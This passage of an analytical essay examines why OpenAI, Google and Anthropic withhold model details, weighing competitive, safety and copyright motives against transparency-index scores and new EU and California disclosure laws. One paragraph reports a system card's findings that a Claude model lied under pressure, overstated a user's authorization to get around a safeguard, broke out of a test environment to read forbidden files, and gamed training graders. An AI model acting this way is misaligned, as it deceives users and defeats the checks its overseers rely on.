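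Unnamed staff have given more specific accounts. In May 2023 The Washington Post reported that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, had told a staff meeting in February that Google would share papers only after it had turned the work into products. According to people who knew about the meeting, he said that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. In April 2025 current and former researchers told the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had made its internal review stricter and was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. The company said on the record that it remained committed to research and that its changes preserved its teams' ability to publish.

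The two accounts, published two years apart in different newspapers, both describe Google delaying papers for commercial reasons. Google's statement to the Financial Times is compatible with a delay, since a team that has to wait six months can still publish. The accounts do not establish how many papers Google held back, or whether it rejected any outright for this reason. They suggest that competition mattered more inside the company than its public documents indicate.

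### Anthropic's stated reason

Anthropic gave its reason early, and it differed from OpenAI's. *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, divided the company's research into capabilities work, which makes AI systems better at tasks in general, and several kinds of safety work. Anthropic said it generally did not publish the capabilities work because it did not want to speed up AI progress. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI had said it expected safety concerns to reduce its publishing, without specifying how. Anthropic's reason was more specific: if progress is dangerous because safety research is behind, a paper that helps every lab build stronger models adds to the danger, even if no reader intends harm.

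The argument fits training methods well, because a technique that makes training cheaper would help everyone who learned it. It fits a parameter count much less well because, as PaLM 2 showed, a model's size and token count can confirm a publicly known trend without teaching anyone how to follow it. Anthropic did not apply its reason to each detail separately, so it is unclear whether the reason was meant to cover Claude's size.

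Anthropic also applied this concern to demonstrating its models, since a strong demonstration can speed up a race by showing competitors what is possible and investors what is worth funding. It wrote in *Core Views* that it had finished an early Claude in 2022 but held it back from public release until the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. Anthropic has since relaxed this part of its policy. It opened the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 by announcing that the model "advances the frontier" in coding and other work. It might reasonably answer that a lab needs leading models to do useful safety research and to have a say in policy. Still, the company now accepts the acceleration from selling its best models but avoids the further acceleration that explaining them would cause, and both choices also help it commercially.

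### What the Claude documents contain

Anthropic's early model cards already gave few details about how its models were built. The 2023 card for Claude 2 described a transformer trained to predict text, then trained further on human feedback and a written set of principles. The March 2024 card for Claude 3 said the hardware came from Amazon's and Google's cloud services and listed the main software Anthropic used. Neither card gave the parameter count or the amount of training compute.

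Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, but its section on training data and process takes up less than one page. Anthropic trained the model on "a proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It removed duplicates and filtered the data. Its web crawler follows site owners' instructions and does not access password-protected pages. After the first stage of training, Anthropic trained the model to be an assistant that follows the values in its "constitution", a document on how Claude should behave. The model's knowledge ends in June 2026. The section omits architecture, size, compute and hardware. Anthropic had disclosed more about hardware for Claude 3.

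By contrast, the section on the model's possible welfare is about 27 pages long and includes interviews with the model about its circumstances. Nearly 50 pages cover alignment, meaning whether the model does what its developer intends, and much of that material is unflattering. Anthropic reported that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, that it sometimes overstated what a user had authorized in order to get around a safeguard, and that it had broken out of a test environment far enough to read files it should not have seen. Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low".

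Anthropic spent about seven pages reviewing what Claude did during training, including cases where it noticed that it was being graded, lied, or found ways to score well without doing the task. But it did not disclose how many training exercises there were or how it designed the whole process. Anthropic withholds facts that would help somebody build a competing model but publishes findings that could drive customers away, so avoiding embarrassment doesn't seem to be its main reason for withholding information.

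The pattern is stable across releases. *Behold Mythos!*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote a single sentence about the system card's training section, finding "no meaningful differences" from earlier ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) covers topics ranging from coding and science to safety, privacy and price.

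### Rivals, China and the share prospectus

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described protecting training methods as a security matter. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that Anthropic told only the staff who needed to know about its "compute multipliers", improvements that get the same result from less compute. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he said that some of the industry's secrets were a few lines of code worth $100 million. He thought Chinese spies were probably trying to steal them, and he wanted the US government to help the labs defend themselves.

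If he is right about the few lines of code, a description of a method can be nearly as valuable as the weights, and easier to steal. This is the best case for guarding methods that anyone at the three labs has made. But it applies to particular tricks, and again gives little reason to withhold the total number of parameters. It also doesn't separate safety from business, because a secret worth $100 million to a Chinese lab is worth as much to OpenAI.

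Anthropic also combines commercial and safety motives when it writes about copying a model through its outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it complained that competitors could acquire its capabilities "at a fraction of the cost" of developing them, and warned that the copies would lack safeguards against uses such as making bioweapons.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against a public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors would therefore be entitled to keep a method secret for financial reasons, for the public purpose, or for both, without deciding which mattered more.

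*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the S-1's roughly 300 pages cover risks. One of those risks is falling behind. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warned that tighter rules in the US and other Western countries could let competitors elsewhere "innovate and scale faster".

Anthropic also told investors in the prospectus that it had delayed training a new base model for more than a month while it strengthened its protection against theft of the weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Labs rarely make such a sacrifice for secrecy. Because the leading labs release new models every couple of months, the delay is better evidence of sincerity than any statement of principle, but only about protecting the weights. Thieves could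 run the model without its safeguards, which would be dangerous, and could sell it, which would cost Anthropic a lot of money. Leaving the parameter count out of a system card requires no sacrifice from the company and doesn't protect against either risk.

### How the reasons compare

Of the three labs, only OpenAI gave its reasons in the same document that left out the details, citing competition and safety in the GPT-4 report. Google left PaLM 2's size and architecture out of its report without explanation, and the public learned of the competitive reason through CNBC. Hassabis also raised a concern about hostile states, but he was talking about research in general. In 2023, Anthropic publicly cited safety and did not mention competition in the same passage. Its later warnings about spies and copying involve both safety and competition.

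Anthropic's reason concerns how fast the whole field moves, so it is also the only one that would still apply if a lab had no competitors. OpenAI's and Google's competitive reasons would stop applying once a model was too old for anyone to want to copy. Yet Google still has not published the size of PaLM 2, which it stopped offering long ago, and OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.

The labs mostly give no reasons for withholding details of their newest models. Anthropic did not explain why the training section of its September 2026 card left out the size, architecture, hardware or compute, and OpenAI gave no reason in the card for GPT-6 Astra either. Withholding these facts was so unusual in 2023 that OpenAI felt it had to say it was doing so, but by 2026 a reader who did not know what earlier reports contained could not tell that anything was missing.

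## How well do competition and safety explain what is withheld?

If competition explains the secrecy, labs should withhold the details that would most help a rival and disclose the rest more freely. They should instead withhold whatever would most help someone cause harm if the reason is safety. Testing this requires a record of what each lab discloses. The most thorough is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a Stanford-led team has published three times since 2023. A "foundation model" is a large model that can serve many purposes, such as GPT-4 or Claude.

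### What the index measures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of the index, scores each company out of 100, with one point for each kind of information it discloses about its leading model and its practices. Of the 100 points, 34 are for how the company built the model, 30 for the model itself, including its risks, and 36 for how people use it and how the company oversees that use. Two researchers scored every item independently, and the companies could then dispute the results.

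The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, which is still the latest. That is close to the first edition's 37. Some of the fall comes from a harder test, since only nine of the 100 items stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, 55 were completely new, and the team deliberately made several others stricter. Some of it also reflects less disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's home page, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

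Comparing companies within one edition is safer. Among the six companies that appeared in all three editions, OpenAI dropped from second place to fifth, while Anthropic rose from the lower half to second. The table gives overall scores for five companies and the share of available points each earned on selected subjects.

| | OpenAI (o3) | Google (Gemini 2.5) | Anthropic (Claude 4) | DeepSeek (R1) | Alibaba (Qwen 3) |
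|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 35 | 41 | 46 | 32 | 26 |
| Model information, such as size and architecture | 0% | 0% | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| How the company got its data | 8% | 33% | 25% | 17% | 17% |
| What the data contains | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Compute | 0% | 11% | 0% | 44% | 11% |
| Risks | 60% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Safety measures | 80% | 40% | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Anthropic's rise came mainly from subjects such as usage policies and data about how people use Claude, and little of it came from model details. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for disclosing how they built their models.

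### What a rival would gain

A training method is probably the most valuable detail to a rival, because a technique that gets the same result with less compute saves money on every later model. How a lab chooses and cleans its data may be nearly as valuable. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls this work the "secret recipe" of many companies' models, developed through a lot of expensive experiments.

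The parameter count and training compute are less useful to competitors. A competitor could use them to estimate what a model costs to train and run, and so how far its owner could cut prices, but not to learn how to build a better one. Google may disclose that it trains on its own chips because that information is of almost no use to competitors.

Competition is a good explanation for why labs withhold methods, but a weaker one for why they withhold a number. A lab might still prefer a blanket rule against disclosure, because facts that are harmless on their own can reveal more when combined. As with PaLM 2, anyone who knows two of a model's size, amount of training data and compute can work out the third, and the energy used in training gives a rough estimate of the compute. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic disclosed nothing to the index about the energy and water used in training or the carbon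 emitted.

In IBM's market, competition favors disclosure. IBM scored 95, including all 34 points for how it built its model. It sells mainly to other businesses, which want to know what is in a model before they build on it, and it advertises its openness as a reason to buy. IBM also had less to protect, because it spent only about $10 million on the model it reported on. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about the models thought to have used the most compute, as one would expect if they were protecting an expensive lead.

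Keeping GPT-4's details secret did not preserve OpenAI's lead for long. Google reported in December 2023 that Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4 on most standard tests, and Anthropic reported much the same for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, a year after GPT-4's announcement. By contrast, OpenAI described GPT-3 in detail in May 2020, and AI21 Labs took about 15 months to offer a model of similar size and ability. The comparison is rough because far more money went into matching GPT-4, and rivals might have caught up sooner with a description to work from. But secrecy clearly wasn't enough to keep well-funded labs from catching up, since they could also hire people who had worked on such models.

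### What the distillation complaints imply

The labs' complaints about distillation complicate the competitive argument. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. OpenAI also accused Moonshot in September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

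The NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation in their joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). They named six Chinese companies and said distillation was the core of the companies' strategy and made development much faster and cheaper.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much of China's progress depends on distillation. After Anthropic accused Alibaba in June, Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the state newspaper Global Times that distillation is a common industry technique and called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026).

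If the labs are right, though, a rival can copy a good deal from a model's outputs without knowing any model details. A lab could reply that rivals copy outputs because the details are secret, and that secrecy at least forces them to send millions of requests, which the lab can try to detect and block. This is a fair defense of hiding a training method but a weak one of hiding the parameter count, because a company that knew Claude's size would still have wanted the 16 million exchanges.

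The complaints about copying better justify hiding the model's raw reasoning, as OpenAI has done since o1. The US agencies listed extracting that reasoning as one of the copiers' more advanced tactics.

### What a dangerous actor would gain

The safety value of withholding a detail depends on who might use it. A terrorist group can't afford to train a leading model, so it would gain little from a description of one and would be better off downloading an open-weight model. A hostile government or a reckless company might be able to afford the training, and could benefit from a method that cuts the cost. Anthropic's argument about speeding up the whole field also applies to methods. A parameter count would help any of these groups very little, and a list of websites even less.

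One exception is a precise account of how a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, which could help someone get around the refusals. But safety measures are among the subjects on which OpenAI and Anthropic disclose most. This isn't reckless, because they usually describe the measures in general terms, but it is hard to see why a lab that feared misuse would describe its safeguards and hide its model's size. Wan and colleagues also note that Anthropic and Google, which cite security to justify withholding other items, both disclosed enough about how they prevent theft of their model weights to earn the point for that item.

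In 2019, OpenAI said that "security through obscurity" no longer worked for GPT-2, which it had already described. That remark can be read as an argument against secrecy or as a reason to withhold the description next time. OpenAI withheld the description of GPT-4, and its rivals caught up within about a year. A year could matter for safety if governments and other labs used it to prepare, and OpenAI had defended its slow release of GPT-2 on those grounds. But it didn't offer that defense for withholding GPT-4's details, and Sutskever said at the time that competition was the more pressing reason.

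Secrecy also harms safety, because outside researchers need some of these details to find flaws. None of the 13 companies in the index disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on. Only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts others would need to rerun their capability tests. Customers, investors and governments rely on those test results.

Neither competition nor safety is a good reason to withhold how much a model's training data overlaps with test questions. A lab can report that a model had seen 5% of a test's questions without revealing anything else about the data, and OpenAI published such figures for GPT-4's exams. A lab could show more sensitive details to a regulator or a few vetted researchers. That would address most of the safety concern, though outsiders would have to trust the people who saw them.

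### The copyright motive

Critics often suggest that labs withhold their training sources because a list could be used against them in court, a motive the labs seldom mention. Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing their data, and cite the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in 2025 to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by authors. The judge had ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic's legal exposure therefore came from where it got the books, which a list of sources would reveal.

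Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece from a European group that campaigns for open access to knowledge, argues that all the major developers train on roughly the same material, which is everything publicly available that they can get. If so, the names of the websites would tell a rival almost nothing new, but they could help a publisher who was considering a lawsuit. The labs withhold those names, which fits the copyright motive better than the competitive one. This reasoning doesn't apply to the proportions and cleaning methods, which a rival would want.

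This is circumstantial evidence. Open Future also suggests that companies may just have been waiting for someone else to go first. Copyright can't explain the secrecy about size, architecture or compute, since those details give an author no grounds to sue. At most it is an additional reason for withholding the data, but it is probably a stronger reason than competition or safety for withholding the names of sources.

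### What the law now requires

Two laws now require developers to publish something about their training data. Neither makes them publish a model's parameter count or training compute.

The European Union's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, partly to help copyright holders enforce their rights, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The Commission's template covers the size of the data, the public datasets used, how the developer processed the data, and the top 10% of website domains by amount of content collected. The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but regulators could enforce it only from August 2, 2026, and most older models have until August 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported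 in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, and Google released Gemini 3 that November. Each company published only a short description of the training data in its model card. In March 2026, open-source developers were still well ahead in publishing summaries, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate...* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). More summaries appeared as enforcement approached.

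California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires a "high-level summary" covering 12 items, including the datasets' sources or owners, whether any are under copyright, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a few short paragraphs long. In it, OpenAI says it used "trillions of tokens", some of which "may be protected by copyright", but names no dataset. Anthropic went through the items one by one and described its web crawler, but also named no datasets. As of January 16, Goodwin had seen no filings from other developers.

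The grades below, which run from A+ to F, come from *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker of the EU summaries by the AI Accountability Lab, an Irish research group.

| | EU summaries | Transparency / usefulness | California filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For some models, on a general help page | C+ / D+ (GPT-6 Astra) | A few short paragraphs |
| Google | One document can cover a whole family of models | C+ / C (Gemini 3 Pro) | None seen by January 16, 2026 |
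| Anthropic | A separate document for each model covered | C / D+ (Fable 5.1) | Item by item, with no datasets named |

When enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, even though the template asks for them. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the example of Reddit, which sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments. Anthropic's summary does not list the sites the company collected data from, so it does not help settle whether Reddit was one of them.

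By December the group had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. Those models include OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, several versions of Gemini and Claude, and IBM's recent Granite models, even though IBM scored 95 on the Stanford index. The list is preliminary, and the group says the documents are very hard to find.

A few developers earned top grades, so it is possible to fill in the form properly. One is the French company Pleias, which trains on openly licensed and public-domain text. It has little to fear from copyright suits, but it also has a much smaller commercial lead to protect than OpenAI, so either could explain its top grade.

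xAI has taken the trade-secret argument to court, in a suit claiming that AB 2013 unconstitutionally forces it to give up valuable secrets. Commentators at the Institute for Law & AI think the compliance of OpenAI and Anthropic weakens that claim, according to the encyclopedia article *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*. It does suggest that a company can file without giving away secrets, but only if California accepts filings as vague as theirs.

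In August 2026 the European Commission used its new powers for the first time, demanding information from leading developers on safety, cybersecurity and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). The AI Accountability Lab says the Commission's AI Office is also investigating the public summaries.

### Open weights without open data

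DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download the models that the index assessed, yet they scored 32 and 26, in the same middle group as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They did much better on model information, since publishing the weights reveals most of the architecture. They earned a single point each on the contents of their data, for disclosing how much they used. They also disclosed far less about risks than OpenAI and Anthropic did.

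Publishing a model's weights but not its training data counts against safety as a reason for withholding the data. Withholding it doesn't keep the model from people who would misuse it, because they can already get the weights. Competition and copyright could still be reasons. OpenAI made a similar choice with gpt-oss, which is on the AI Accountability Lab's list of models with no EU summary.

DeepSeek also disclosed the hardware and duration of R1's final training run, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not do for the models in the index. A company that is catching up has less to lose from disclosing these details than the leader does. But DeepSeek was still a strong enough competitor a year later that both OpenAI and Anthropic complained about it.
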